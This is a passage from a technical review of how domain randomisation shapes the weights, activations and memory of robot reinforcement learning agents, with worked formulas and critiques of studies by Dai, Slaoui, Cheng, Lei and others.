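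XFD's real-world gain is large, but the comparison may overstate it. Yao and colleagues chose the randomised agent's ranges to give the best training performance in simulation. Since wide ranges usually lower training performance, this could select ranges too narrow for the real world. The ten runs also appear to test a single trained agent per method, so they do not measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

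Yao and colleagues also present saliency maps in which the XFD agent responds mainly to lane markings, road edges and obstacles, while the other two agents respond more to the background. They acknowledge that a plausible map does not guarantee good driving. The maps are also weak evidence because the training objective directly shaped those of the XFD agent. Using the teacher as a guide is a further problem, because XFD protects whatever the teacher responds to, relevant or not, and the teacher's own maps were rather scattered and included parts of the background.

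The student also differed from the randomised agent in several ways: the Fourier changes, their gradual introduction, the teacher's example and the penalties on its saliency maps. Any of these could account for much of the improvement. Training another student with the same Fourier changes spread evenly over the image would show whether the saliency maps helped to choose better changes, but Yao and colleagues do not report such a test.

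## How does randomisation change a network's weights?

A trained network's weights are the same for every image, so they are a more stable record of what an agent learned than saliency maps, which may differ from image to image. Dai and colleagues compared the weights of their 40 reaching agents, half of which had trained with visual randomisation. They also disabled single filters and returned whole layers to an earlier state to see how much the agents' success depended on them.

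Looking at the weights directly is not much help. Dai and colleagues cite work by Such and colleagues, who found that among reinforcement learning agents trained with gradients, those with more structured filters tended to perform better, but that agents trained with evolutionary algorithms did well with filters that had no visible pattern. Dai and colleagues therefore looked for numbers that summarise a filter.

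### The size and spatial structure of a filter

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, with one grid for each channel of its input. The L1 norm measures the size of a grid $W$ by adding up its weights without their signs:

$$\|W\|_1=\sum_{m,n}|W_{m,n}|$$

Since training starts from small random weights, a large norm usually means that training changed the filter a lot.

The second measure, power spectral entropy, describes how the weights are arranged. Any grid of numbers is a sum of wave patterns, such as stripes of various widths and directions. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave in a grid with $M$ rows and $N$ columns:

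$$\hat{W}_{u,v}=\sum_{m,n}W_{m,n}\,e^{-2\pi j\,(um/M+vn/N)}$$

Here $j=\sqrt{-1}$, the row number $m$ and the column number $n$ both start from 0, and $u$ and $v$ are the wave's frequencies down and across the grid. The square of a wave's strength is its power. Dividing each power by the total gives shares $p_{u,v}$ that add up to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly the power is spread:

$$p_{u,v}=\frac{|\hat{W}_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{u',v'}|\hat{W}_{u',v'}|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_{u,v}p_{u,v}\ln p_{u,v}$$

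The entropy is 0 if one wave has all the power and $\ln(MN)$ if every wave has the same power, so low entropy means strong spatial structure.

Two filters with two rows and two columns show what the measure detects and what it misses:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ consists of vertical stripes and $B$ is a single spike. A grid of this size has only four waves, and each is a pattern of plus and minus ones. We find a wave's strength by multiplying each weight in the filter by the matching entry in the pattern and adding up the results. For the spike, we first subtract the mean of 1/4, which leaves one weight of 3/4 and three of −1/4.

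| Wave | Strength in the stripes | Strength in the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes | 4 | 1 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 1 |
| **Entropy** | 0 | $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ |

The maximum entropy for four waves is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, but subtracting the mean always removes the constant wave, so the highest score a filter of this size can then get is $\ln 3$. Without the subtraction, the spike's power spreads equally over all four waves and its entropy is exactly $\ln 4$. Either way, the spike gets the worst possible score for structure, even though a filter that picks out a single point is hardly disordered. A filter of random numbers usually scores a little lower than the spike, because its powers are equal only on average. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses strongly localised features, but say it otherwise agrees well with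 human judgement.

The two measures are independent of each other. Doubling every weight doubles the norm and leaves the entropy unchanged.

### Forty networks compared

Dai and colleagues pooled all the grids from the 20 randomised agents and all those from the 20 standard agents, then compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test. For any value $x$, let $F_R(x)$ be the share of the randomised agents' grids that score below $x$, and $F_S(x)$ the same share for the standard agents. The K-S statistic is the largest gap between the two:

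$$D=\max_x|F_R(x)-F_S(x)|$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

| Measure | Layer | K-S statistic | p-value | Randomised agents' filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1 | 0.072 | 0.014 | little changed |
| L1 norm | 2 | 0.285 | about 0 | larger |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.251 | $5.7\times10^{-27}$ | more structured |
| Entropy | 2 | 0.044 | $3.3\times10^{-9}$ | slightly more structured |

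The randomised agents thus had larger weights in the second layer and more spatial structure in the first. The greater spatial structure fits the pictures from activation maximisation, in which most of the randomised agents' first-layer filters responded to edge-like patterns. Even for the largest of these differences, the distributions for standard and randomised agents overlap a great deal. A statistic of 0.285 would arise, for example, if half of the standard agents' grids had a norm below some value and 21.5% of the randomised agents' grids did.

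The larger norms are hard to interpret, because a network can have larger weights in one layer and still compute the same thing. After each convolutional layer, these agents apply a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a filter's weights and its bias (a constant added to its response) therefore doubles its output, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to that output cancels the change. The larger norms do suggest that an agent can be robust without the small weights encouraged by weight decay, a common method against overfitting.

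### Twenty networks or ten thousand filters?

The p-values in the table are less convincing than they look, because the K-S test treats every grid as an independent observation. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. The published figures imply that each group had about 1,000 grids in the first layer and 10,000 in the second, but these came from only 20 networks per group. Filters in the same network are not independent, because they start from the same seed, train on the same images and adjust to one another.

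For the entropy of the second layer, the two distributions never differ by more than 4.4 percentage points, yet the p-value is about three in a billion because the test counts 10,000 observations in each.

If all the grids in a network were copies of one another, each group would effectively have only 20 observations. The p-values for the two largest differences would then be about 0.4 and 0.55, which is no evidence of a difference. The truth must lie between this extreme and the one where all the grids are independent. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of observations by $1+(k-1)r$, where $k$ is the number of grids per network and $r$ is the correlation between grids in the same network. If we assume a correlation of 0.1, each group has fewer than 200 effective observations in both layers. The two large differences would still have p-values below 0.001, but the two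 small ones would no longer be statistically significant. This is only a rough guide, because the correction was designed for averages and nobody has published the actual correlation.

Dai and colleagues also examined the norms and distribution shapes of all the agents' weights and found no consistent trend across layers. They then reported the two most meaningful measures. Choosing measures after looking at the results makes chance findings more likely, which is another reason not to take the p-values literally.

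A better test would reduce each network to one number, such as the average entropy of its first layer. Researchers could then shuffle the labels "randomised" and "standard" among networks with the same robot and inputs, and count how often a shuffle gives a difference at least as large as the real one. An earlier version of the paper came closer to this by comparing the filters from one seed with those from the other seeds, and it also reported differences between randomised and standard agents.

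### Disabling one filter at a time

Dai and colleagues used unit ablation to test whether an agent needs a particular filter, which statistics of this kind do not show. They went through every filter in both convolutional layers, setting one filter's output to zero at a time while leaving the others intact, and tested the agent each time. They used the best of the five seeds for each kind of agent and tested it on 80 targets for the Fetch or 125 for the Jaco, with plain visuals and with noise added to the images.

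They had expected randomised agents to be more redundant, with several filters having overlapping functions. Removing one filter should then reduce performance less, and success rates should vary less between ablations.

The randomised agents did not show the expected redundancy. With noisy images, they performed better than standard agents when a filter was missing. The earlier version of the paper interpreted this as a sign of redundancy, but the revised version rejects that interpretation because the randomised agents already handled noise better with all their filters intact. Suppose one agent's success rate ranges from 85% to 95% as different filters are disabled, and another's from 50% to 60% (invented numbers). The first agent is better throughout, but both vary by ten percentage points, so neither is more redundant by this measure.

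The effect of ablation depended more on the robot and the layer than on randomisation. Ablation hardly affected the Fetch agents, whose task was easier, but its effects on the Jaco agents varied. The effects varied more in the first layer than in the second, because a few first-layer filters were very important. Dai and colleagues think this fits the activation-maximisation images, which were more diverse in the first layer.

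Sometimes an agent did better with a filter removed, but only in conditions it had not trained in, such as noisy images. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. A filter that helps with familiar images could mislead the agent on unfamiliar ones. Chance may also have contributed. If removing a filter only raised or lowered the success rate at random, the best result from several dozen removals would probably still beat the intact agent.

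Disabling filters one at a time also leaves some results ambiguous. If disabling a filter has no effect, the agent may have another filter that does the same job, or it may never have used the disabled one. Telling these cases apart would require disabling filters in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size. A layer with 32 filters has 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three.

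### Returning a layer to an earlier state

Ablation can also reset a layer to the weights it had earlier in training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved copies of image classifiers at several points during training. After training, they replaced the weights $\theta_l^T$ of one layer $l$ with an earlier copy $\theta_l^t$, left the other layers unchanged, and tested the network without further training. They call the layer ambient if performance holds up even with its initial random weights ($t=0$), and critical if performance collapses.

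In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced any layer's weights with new random numbers, the network did no better than guessing, presumably because the trained layers had adapted to the particular random numbers the others started with. More layers were critical when the task was harder, and fewer were when the layers were wider.

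The researchers also measured how far each layer's weights had moved during training. This distance did not predict which layers were critical, which is another reason to be careful with weight norms. In a 152-layer network, resetting all the ambient layers at once gave poor results, but the researchers could reset about half of them together if they grouped the layers well.

With reaching agents, the same method can show how long each layer keeps learning something useful. If an agent trained for 5,000 rounds fails when one layer is reset to its weights from round 1,000, that layer must have learned something important after that round. In Dai and colleagues' agents, the later layers could mostly be reset to their weights from the first few rounds without the agent failing. In nearly all of the agents, the recurrent layer could even be reset to its initial weights, although training had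 changed it noticeably. A recurrent layer with random weights still carries information forward, so these agents could still use the past, and the randomised agents depended on their hidden state more than the standard agents did.

The randomised agents kept learning for longer than the standard ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that randomised agents need more capacity for learning representations, the internal features that a network computes from its input. In the randomised Jaco agent without proprioception, which had the hardest task, every layer was somewhat important.

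An agent may need more time without needing more capacity, though. These agents earned a reward only for reaching the target, so an agent that was slow to recognise the target had fewer successes to learn from. The test also used the simulator's plain visuals, which the randomised agents without proprioception already handled less well.

Longer learning could also explain the larger and more structured filters. Once a standard agent reaches nearly every target, it has little left to learn and its weights may stop changing much, while a randomised agent's weights keep changing. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) reports that ordinary training makes the filters of image networks smoother, without a randomised simulator. Comparing randomised and standard agents when each first reaches the same success rate could separate the two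 explanations.

### Humanoid controllers with the same initial weights

Dai and colleagues trained each agent from its own random initial weights, so they could compare the distributions of weights between networks but not individual weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared individual weights in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*. They used PPO to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, dance and perform a spinning kick. For each motion, they trained two networks from the same initial weights, one with randomisation and one without.

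These networks use three layers of weights to turn readings such as joint angles, joint velocities and the direction of gravity into target angles for 29 joints. They have no camera and no memory. Training randomised three properties. Foot friction varied between 0.3 and 1.2. The torso's centre of mass shifted by up to 3 centimetres along each axis for walking and up to 5 for dancing. Each joint sensor had a constant error of up to 0.015 radians, a little under one degree. The program drew these values once for each of 4,096 parallel simulators and kept them throughout training, so every update combined experience from thousands of slightly different robots.

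Cheng and colleagues displayed the first-layer weights as heat maps. The maps of the randomised and standard networks looked very similar overall, but subtracting one set of weights from the other left a substantial difference. This difference had a pattern that resembled the weights of a trained network.

That pattern largely reflects the robot's body. In networks trained for all three motions, the weights were largest for inputs from the waist and the hip joints that swing the legs forwards and backwards, followed by the other leg joints and then the arms. Cheng and colleagues call this a kinematic prior. The same pattern appeared in networks that learned by imitating the trained ones, without any reward.

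A structured difference is less surprising than it may seem. Suppose that in both networks the weights for input $i$ vary with a standard deviation $s_i$, and that corresponding weights in the two networks have a correlation $r$. The variance of their difference is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_R-W_S)=2s_i^2(1-r)$$

so the difference is largest for the inputs with the largest weights. Any two networks with the same general pattern would give a structured difference, unless their weights matched almost exactly. Two standard networks that started from the same weights but met different random events in training might differ in the same way. Cheng and colleagues do not report that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from randomisation.

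They also tried to move gradually from one network to the other by blending the weights:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_S+\alpha\,\theta_R$$

The blended network is the standard network at $\alpha=0$ and the randomised one at $\alpha=1$. Blends between the two failed for some motions. The difference between the two sets of weights also did not work as a network on its own. Cheng and colleagues conclude that randomisation reorganises the weights rather than simply shifting them in one direction.

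Blending two networks' weights can fail even if the networks do exactly the same thing. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. It multiplies the input by 4 both when $a=1$ and $b=4$ and when $a=4$ and $b=1$. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 2.5, so the network multiplies the input by 6.25 instead of 4.

The study contains a real case of this. Cheng and colleagues trained a copy of each reinforcement learning network by imitation, starting from the same initial weights. Originals and copies both succeeded in more than 99% of simulated episodes, but blends of the two could not complete the motion. Failed blending is therefore not specific to randomisation and is weak evidence of whether two networks behave differently. The originals also tended to have larger weights than their copies, so weight size was again a poor guide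 to behaviour.

In both studies, randomised networks differ from standard ones in ways that look organised, but still have much in common with them. The K-S statistics indicate a large overlap between the distributions, and the humanoids' heat maps show the same general pattern.

Most of the detailed findings cannot be compared. "Spatial structure" in a camera filter means a pattern across neighbouring pixels. The humanoid's inputs are a list of joints in an order set by convention, so spectral entropy would mean very little there. Dai and colleagues randomised colours and textures, while Cheng and colleagues randomised physical and sensor properties. The larger norms appeared in the reaching agents' second layer, but Cheng and colleagues mostly analyse the first layer and give no comparable figures for the effect of randomisation. They acknowledge that the effect of randomisation on deeper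 layers is still poorly understood.

### Could trainers reward spatial structure directly?

Randomising a simulator can be expensive, and sometimes it is not feasible. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest using the entropy of the filters as an extra training objective. In its simplest form, the network would minimise

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(W_k)$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual loss, $K$ is the number of filter grids and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope would be to get the more robust filters of a randomised agent without the randomised simulator.

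Nobody appears to have tested this on a reinforcement learning agent in place of randomisation. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, Guo and Ouyang (2020) limit the frequencies in a network's filters and learn the useful range during training. They report better resistance to adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause mistakes, and better transfer to new image collections without further training. *Filter Bank Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that pulls filters towards a set of standard patterns, such as edges and textures at various angles. In object recognition, it led to faster learning and better generalisation than weight decay.

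Both results suggest that shaping the filters can help, but neither method minimises spectral entropy. The choice of measure matters because there are several kinds of structure. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient* measures smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights and dividing the total by the L1 norm. In that paper, image networks given smoother initial filters coped better with slightly distorted images. A filter whose weights are all equal is perfectly smooth, and the striped filter $A$ is not smooth at all from left to right, yet both have the lowest possible entropy. An entropy penalty would therefore favour both filters equally and discourage the spike, even if the agent needed to detect a small target.

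*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) avoids the choice by letting the network use any filters, provided that its responses do not depend heavily on fine texture. The method blurs each training image and encourages the network to respond to the blurred version much as it does to the original. This is closer to what visual randomisation does, since both influence the network by changing the image.

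The proposed penalty might produce structured filters without making agents more robust, because such filters may be a by-product of learning to cope with varied images rather than the reason randomised agents cope with them. An experiment could settle this by training agents with the penalty, with randomisation, with both and with neither, then giving them all the same held-out tests.

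## Do the agent's representations ignore what was randomised?

A network's activations change from image to image while its weights stay the same, so the activations can show how the agent responds to a change in the scene. If only the colour of a table changes, from green to pink, the right movement stays the same. An agent trained with randomisation could produce that movement in two ways. Its network may be invariant to the colour, meaning that it discards the colour at some layer and all later layers compute the same thing for both tables. Or the network may keep the colour and act on it, for example by using one method to find the target on light tables and another on dark ones.

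An agent that ignores colour and one that learns separate methods for different colours can both succeed on familiar colours, but the second may have no method that works on new ones. A network can also keep the colour without using it. Suppose that one layer computes the target's position and the table's brightness, and the next layer uses only the position. A probe (a small model trained to read a given fact from a network's activations) could recover the brightness perfectly, even though the brightness would have no effect on the arm.

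### Measuring how mixed the activations are

Dai and colleagues looked for invariance by measuring entanglement, which is how thoroughly activations from different test conditions are mixed together. Their measure, the soft nearest neighbour loss, comes from earlier work that Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, extended. Each point $x_i$ is a set of activations, and its label $y_i$ is the condition it came from. For each point, imagine drawing one of the other points at random, with nearby points much more likely than distant ones. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the drawn point has the same label. For $b$ points it is

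$$l=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ determines how quickly a point's weight falls with distance.

Suppose $T=1$ and two classes lie on a line, one with points at 0 and 1 and the other with points at 10 and 11. For the point at 0, the other point in its class has weight $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, while the points in the other class have weights $e^{-100}$ and $e^{-121}$, which are practically zero. The probability of drawing the same class is almost 1, so the loss is about 0. If both classes instead have points at 0 and 1, the weights for a point at 0 are 0.37 for its own class and $1+0.37$ for the other. The probability is then $0.37/1.74\approx0.21$ and the loss is about 1.55. The loss is the same for the other three points.

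Frosst and colleagues mostly applied the measure to image classifiers, which have to tell the classes apart. Dai and colleagues used the test conditions as the classes, and they regard a high score as a sign of robustness because an agent should mostly ignore those conditions.

### A temperature of zero

The paper by Dai and colleagues gives the temperature for its scores as $T=0$, but the formula divides by $T$, so the temperature can't be exactly zero. It can't be very close to zero either. As $T$ approaches zero, a point's contribution tends to zero if its nearest neighbour has the same label and to infinity if it does not. Apart from exact ties, the average would therefore tend to either zero or infinity, whereas the published scores lie between 0.08 and 1.37. Perhaps the zero is the logarithm of the temperature, which would make $T=1$, or the starting value of a search for the best temperature.

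The loss depends on the temperature $T$. If each of two classes has one point at 0 and one at 1, the loss is 1.55 at $T=1$, but it falls towards $\ln 3\approx1.10$ as the temperature rises and grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Frosst and colleagues remove this dependence by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures, which also makes the score independent of the scale of the activations. Without knowing the temperature, we can compare the agents' scores with one another but not with scores from other studies, and another temperature might change the size of the differences between agents.

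Dai and colleagues also calculated the loss from a two-dimensional map of the activations rather than from the activations themselves. They made the map with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. They write that this follows the original work by Frosst and colleagues, but that work defines the loss on the raw inputs or on a hidden layer, and uses t-SNE to illustrate the result when comparing real and generated images. Two dimensions can't preserve every difference between activations, so conditions that are mixed on the plane may still be easy to separate in the network.

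### The scores of the reaching agents

The table gives the scores for all eight kinds of agent.

| Agent | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, standard, without proprioception | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch, randomised, without proprioception | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Fetch, standard, with proprioception | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
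| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Jaco, standard, without proprioception | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Jaco, randomised, without proprioception | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Jaco, standard, with proprioception | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.37 |

The randomised agent scores higher than its standard counterpart in all 16 comparisons. The differences are largest for the Jaco agents with proprioception, where the randomised agent scores 1.37 in the recurrent layer and the standard agent 0.66. For the Jaco agents without proprioception, the randomised agent leads by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the later layers. Dai and colleagues give no uncertainties for the scores, so differences this small may be due to chance. Entanglement also tends to rise through the network, as expected if later layers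 discard some of the visual differences. In three of the four kinds of Jaco agent, though, it first drops slightly between the two convolutional layers.

Dai and colleagues conclude that randomisation makes agents "largely invariant to nuisance visual factors", and that these agents do not use different strategies for different conditions, but the scores support a weaker claim. A loss of 1.37 means that the typical probability of drawing a neighbour from the same condition is $e^{-1.37}$, or about 25%, compared with 52% for the standard agent. If the scores cover the plain scene and all seven changes equally, complete mixing would give about 12.5%, so even the most entangled layer in the study still grouped activations somewhat by condition.

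The joint readings may account for part of the high score. They enter the network at the fully connected layer, and a change in the image does not alter them directly. An agent that relies on them more will therefore tend to have more similar activations across visual conditions, whether or not its vision is invariant. The randomised Jaco agent with proprioception relied on them heavily, since it could still reach the target when its arm was invisible. The joint readings can't explain its higher scores in the convolutional layers, which receive only the image.

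The agents' behaviour could also affect the scores. If the activations come from each agent's own attempts at the tests, as the description suggests, an agent misled by a red cube would have moved its arm to unusual places and so received different images. Its activations would look less mixed partly because it had failed. A cleaner comparison would give every network images of the same arm and target positions under each condition.

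### Mixed activations and success

Dai and colleagues also plotted the activations of the Jaco agents with proprioception. The activations for scenes with an extra object or a moved camera were typically mixed with those for normal scenes. The activations for scenes with a reflective floor were also mixed in for the randomised agent. Those for scenes with noise or changed lighting remained the most separate.

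This pattern only partly matches the success rates. The randomised agent's activations for noisy images were separate from those for normal images, but it still succeeded in 90% of trials with noise. When the camera was moved, its activations were mixed with the normal ones, yet its success rate fell to 36%. The standard agent's activations for scenes with the red cube were also much like its normal ones, but it reached the target in only 26% of those scenes.

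Invariance helps only with changes that leave the right action unchanged. When the camera has moved, mixing may be part of the problem, because an agent that processes the image as usual will aim at the wrong place. To correct its aim, it would have to represent that the camera had moved.

The agents had also trained with random colours and textures, whereas the classes in these scores were held-out changes such as noise, extra objects and a moved camera. Entanglement between these classes shows how far an agent's representations generalise. Testing whether the agent ignores what was randomised would require varying the randomised colours themselves.

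### Recolouring the same moments

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues made this more direct test in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agents balanced a pole on a simulated cart, using images with a plain background. One agent trained only on a white background. Another, the randomised agent, trained on backgrounds drawn from half of all possible colours. A third trained with a penalty, described below, for responding to the background. The researchers recorded a series of states on a white background, recoloured the background, and compared the activations in the last hidden layer. The cart and pole were in the same positions each time, so any difference had to come from the colour.

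In t-SNE plots, the randomised agent's activations for pink and green backgrounds formed separate groups. The same happened with another randomised agent trained on very dark and very light backgrounds. The randomised agent evidently still represented the background colour, although it was irrelevant to the task.

The background colour does not affect the reward, so a perfect agent would predict the same future reward for every colour. Averaged over ten training seeds, the standard deviation of the predictions across colours was 10.1 for the agent trained on white, 6.2 for the randomised agent and 3.7 for the agent with the penalty. Randomisation therefore made the predictions less dependent on colour but not independent of it. This is compatible with the higher entanglement that Dai and colleagues found, but not with the stronger claim that randomised agents are largely invariant. However,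 the randomised cart-pole agent had learned its task less well than the others, and its representations might have become more similar across colours with more training.

An even simpler experiment shows why training need not produce invariance. An agent had to cross a three-by-three grid, where two routes were equally good. Along with its position, it received a number, +5 or −5, that had no effect on the task. Agents trained with randomisation chose the same route for both numbers in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the number determined the route, but this did not reduce the agent's reward, so it had no incentive to change.

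### Two domains that look aligned

Newer work on robot policies shows that a two-dimensional plot can be very misleading. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies trained jointly on two domains, such as a simulator and a real robot. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. To produce a movement, they start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the robot's observations.

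The policies carried out three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and tidying a mug away. For each task, training combined 50 human demonstrations from the target domain with about 3,000 simulated ones. In some experiments the target domain was a real robot, and in others it was a second simulator with different visuals, different physics or both. A mixing ratio set how much weight each dataset had in training.

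Lei and colleagues plotted the activations with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. At suitable mixing ratios, the encoder's final features for the two domains overlapped in the plots. But a small two-layer probe trained on the same features identified the domain with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting.

These two findings can both be true. Suppose the activations vary a lot with the positions of the objects, and only slightly, but consistently, with the domain. A two-dimensional plot will mostly show the variation in position, while a probe can use whichever combination of all the dimensions reveals the domain. High entanglement in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't rule out that the agent still represents the lighting or the texture. Dai and colleagues did not report such a probe for their test conditions.

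The overlap between the two domains was still useful. When Lei and colleagues added a training objective that pushed the domains' activations apart, average success fell from 0.52 to 0.47, and success declined in all three tasks. In most settings, policies whose activations were closer across domains also succeeded more often, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

The exception was a pair of simulators that looked alike but had different physics. For this pair, the correlation could be negative, and in two of the three tasks the policies succeeded less often than when the visuals also differed. This is probably because the images no longer indicated which physics applied. *Empirical Analysis* found much the same for another imitation policy, which pushed an object across a flat surface.

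*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) found that probes could distinguish simulated from real inputs even at the network's final activation. A layer that receives only the previous layer's output can't recover information missing from it, so every earlier layer must have kept this information too. Removing the visual differences between the two domains lowered the success rate, because the physics still differed and required different actions.

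Visual randomisation usually gives the agent no such incentive. If a trainer draws the table's colour independently of its friction, the agent has no reason to remember the colour. The joint-training results therefore show only that a plot can't rule out that randomised agents retain colour, not that they do retain it. With dynamics randomisation, an agent can benefit from working out the friction or the mass, and researchers have used probes to look for such parameters in its memory.

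### Training with an invariance penalty

If randomisation alone does not produce invariance, a trainer can ask for it explicitly. The third cart-pole agent of Slaoui and colleagues acted only in the white version of the task. For each image $s$, the program also made a recoloured copy $\phi(s)$ and ran both through the network. Training minimised

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\|f(s)-f(\phi(s))\|_2^2\right]$$

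where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $f$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns the task in one consistent setting, while the second term pulls the activations for the two images together.

Slaoui and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on how much the action probabilities can differ between two versions of the same scene, measured by total variation distance. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the expected returns $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ in the two versions satisfy

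$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\le\frac{2r_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A smaller $\delta$ therefore guarantees more even performance, but the guarantee is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, returns can differ by at most 200 in any case, and the bound is below 200 only if $\delta$ is less than 0.01. The bound also limits only the difference between returns. A policy that ignores the image has $\delta=0$ but may fail equally in every version, so the ordinary loss has to stay in the objective.

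In the cart-pole task, the agent with the penalty learned about as fast as the one trained only on white, whether the colours came from an eighth of the colour range or half of it. The agent with plain randomisation learned more slowly on the smaller range and reached lower scores on the larger one. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, a PPO agent with plain randomisation failed to learn, while agents with the penalty learned to drive and coped with the recoloured scenes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped only slightly.

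The penalty's effect also depends on which layer it is applied to. Aractingi and colleagues had independently proposed penalising differences in the network's output. When Slaoui and colleagues tried this on the cart-pole task, a stronger penalty made scores more even across colours but interfered with learning. They did not find this trade-off when they penalised differences in the last hidden layer instead, perhaps because the final layer could then learn from the reward alone.

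The benefit did not extend beyond the training range. Slaoui and colleagues trained the cart-pole agents without any of the darker greys, then tested them on backgrounds from white to black. Both the randomised agent and the one with the penalty did badly on colours far from those in training. The penalty makes a network treat the sampled colours alike, but it does not constrain how the network treats other colours.

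### Does enforced invariance improve transfer?

Slaoui and colleagues tested their penalty only in simulation, so their results don't show whether it helps on a real robot. Lei and colleagues tested forced alignment on a real robot, though again with imitation policies. Optimal transport penalised the distance between the two domains' distributions of activations. Adversarial alignment trained a classifier to distinguish the domains and trained the encoder to make it misclassify them. They also tried giving the policy a domain label, both alone and combined with adversarial alignment of the remaining features.

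The table pools their results over three tasks and three mixing ratios, with 30 trials of each combination. The policy trained only on real demonstrations had 90 trials in total.

| Training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 28% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 39% |
| With optimal transport | 39% |
| With adversarial alignment | 38% |
| With a domain label | 40% |
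| With a domain label and adversarial alignment | 52% |
| The same, with less weight on the label when acting | 54% |

Neither alignment nor the label made a difference overall on its own, but together they added 14 to 16 percentage points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. (The averages in the paper are higher because they use the best mixing ratio for each task.) In simulation, alignment alone helped when the mixing ratio was suitable but did harm when one domain dominated the training. The combined method lets the policy use what the domains have in common while still distinguishing between them.

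Amiranashvili and colleagues pre-trained an image encoder to be invariant to the randomisation, which consistently improved results on randomised control tasks and a stacking task. The encoder was a starting point for reinforcement learning, so the gain does not show that the finished agents were invariant. *VIBR* (2023) instead trains the value function to be independent of the view, without adding a separate loss for the representations.

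## What does the agent remember about its environment?

An agent that does not know how heavy or slippery an object is can do better if it remembers how the object responded to earlier pushes. A recurrent network can keep this information only in its hidden state. Researchers have studied what agents trained with domain randomisation store there by disturbing the hidden state and measuring how behaviour changed, and by training probes to predict physical properties from it.

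### Freezing the hidden state

The reaching agents that Dai and colleagues trained have a common type of recurrent layer, long short-term memory (LSTM). It carries two lists of numbers, the hidden state $h$ and the cell state $c$, which together serve as its memory. At each timestep the layer uses the current input and $h_{t-1}$ to calculate how much of the old cell state to keep ($f_t$), what to add ($g_t$, scaled by $i_t$) and how much to pass on ($o_t$):

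$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Dai and colleagues disabled the memory by holding both states constant. The layer could still respond to the current image, but it received nothing from earlier ones. They used each agent's average values from normal episodes instead of zeros, because a network may use its hidden state as a fixed offset, and zeros would have removed the offset as well.

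| Agent | Normal success | Success with frozen memory | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, standard, without proprioception | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Fetch, standard, with proprioception | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Fetch, randomised, without proprioception | 0.98 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | 1.00 | 0.84 | 84% |
| Jaco, standard, without proprioception | 1.00 | 0.92 | 92% |
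| Jaco, standard, with proprioception | 1.00 | 0.94 | 95% |
| Jaco, randomised, without proprioception | 0.65 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 0.99 | 0.75 | 75% |

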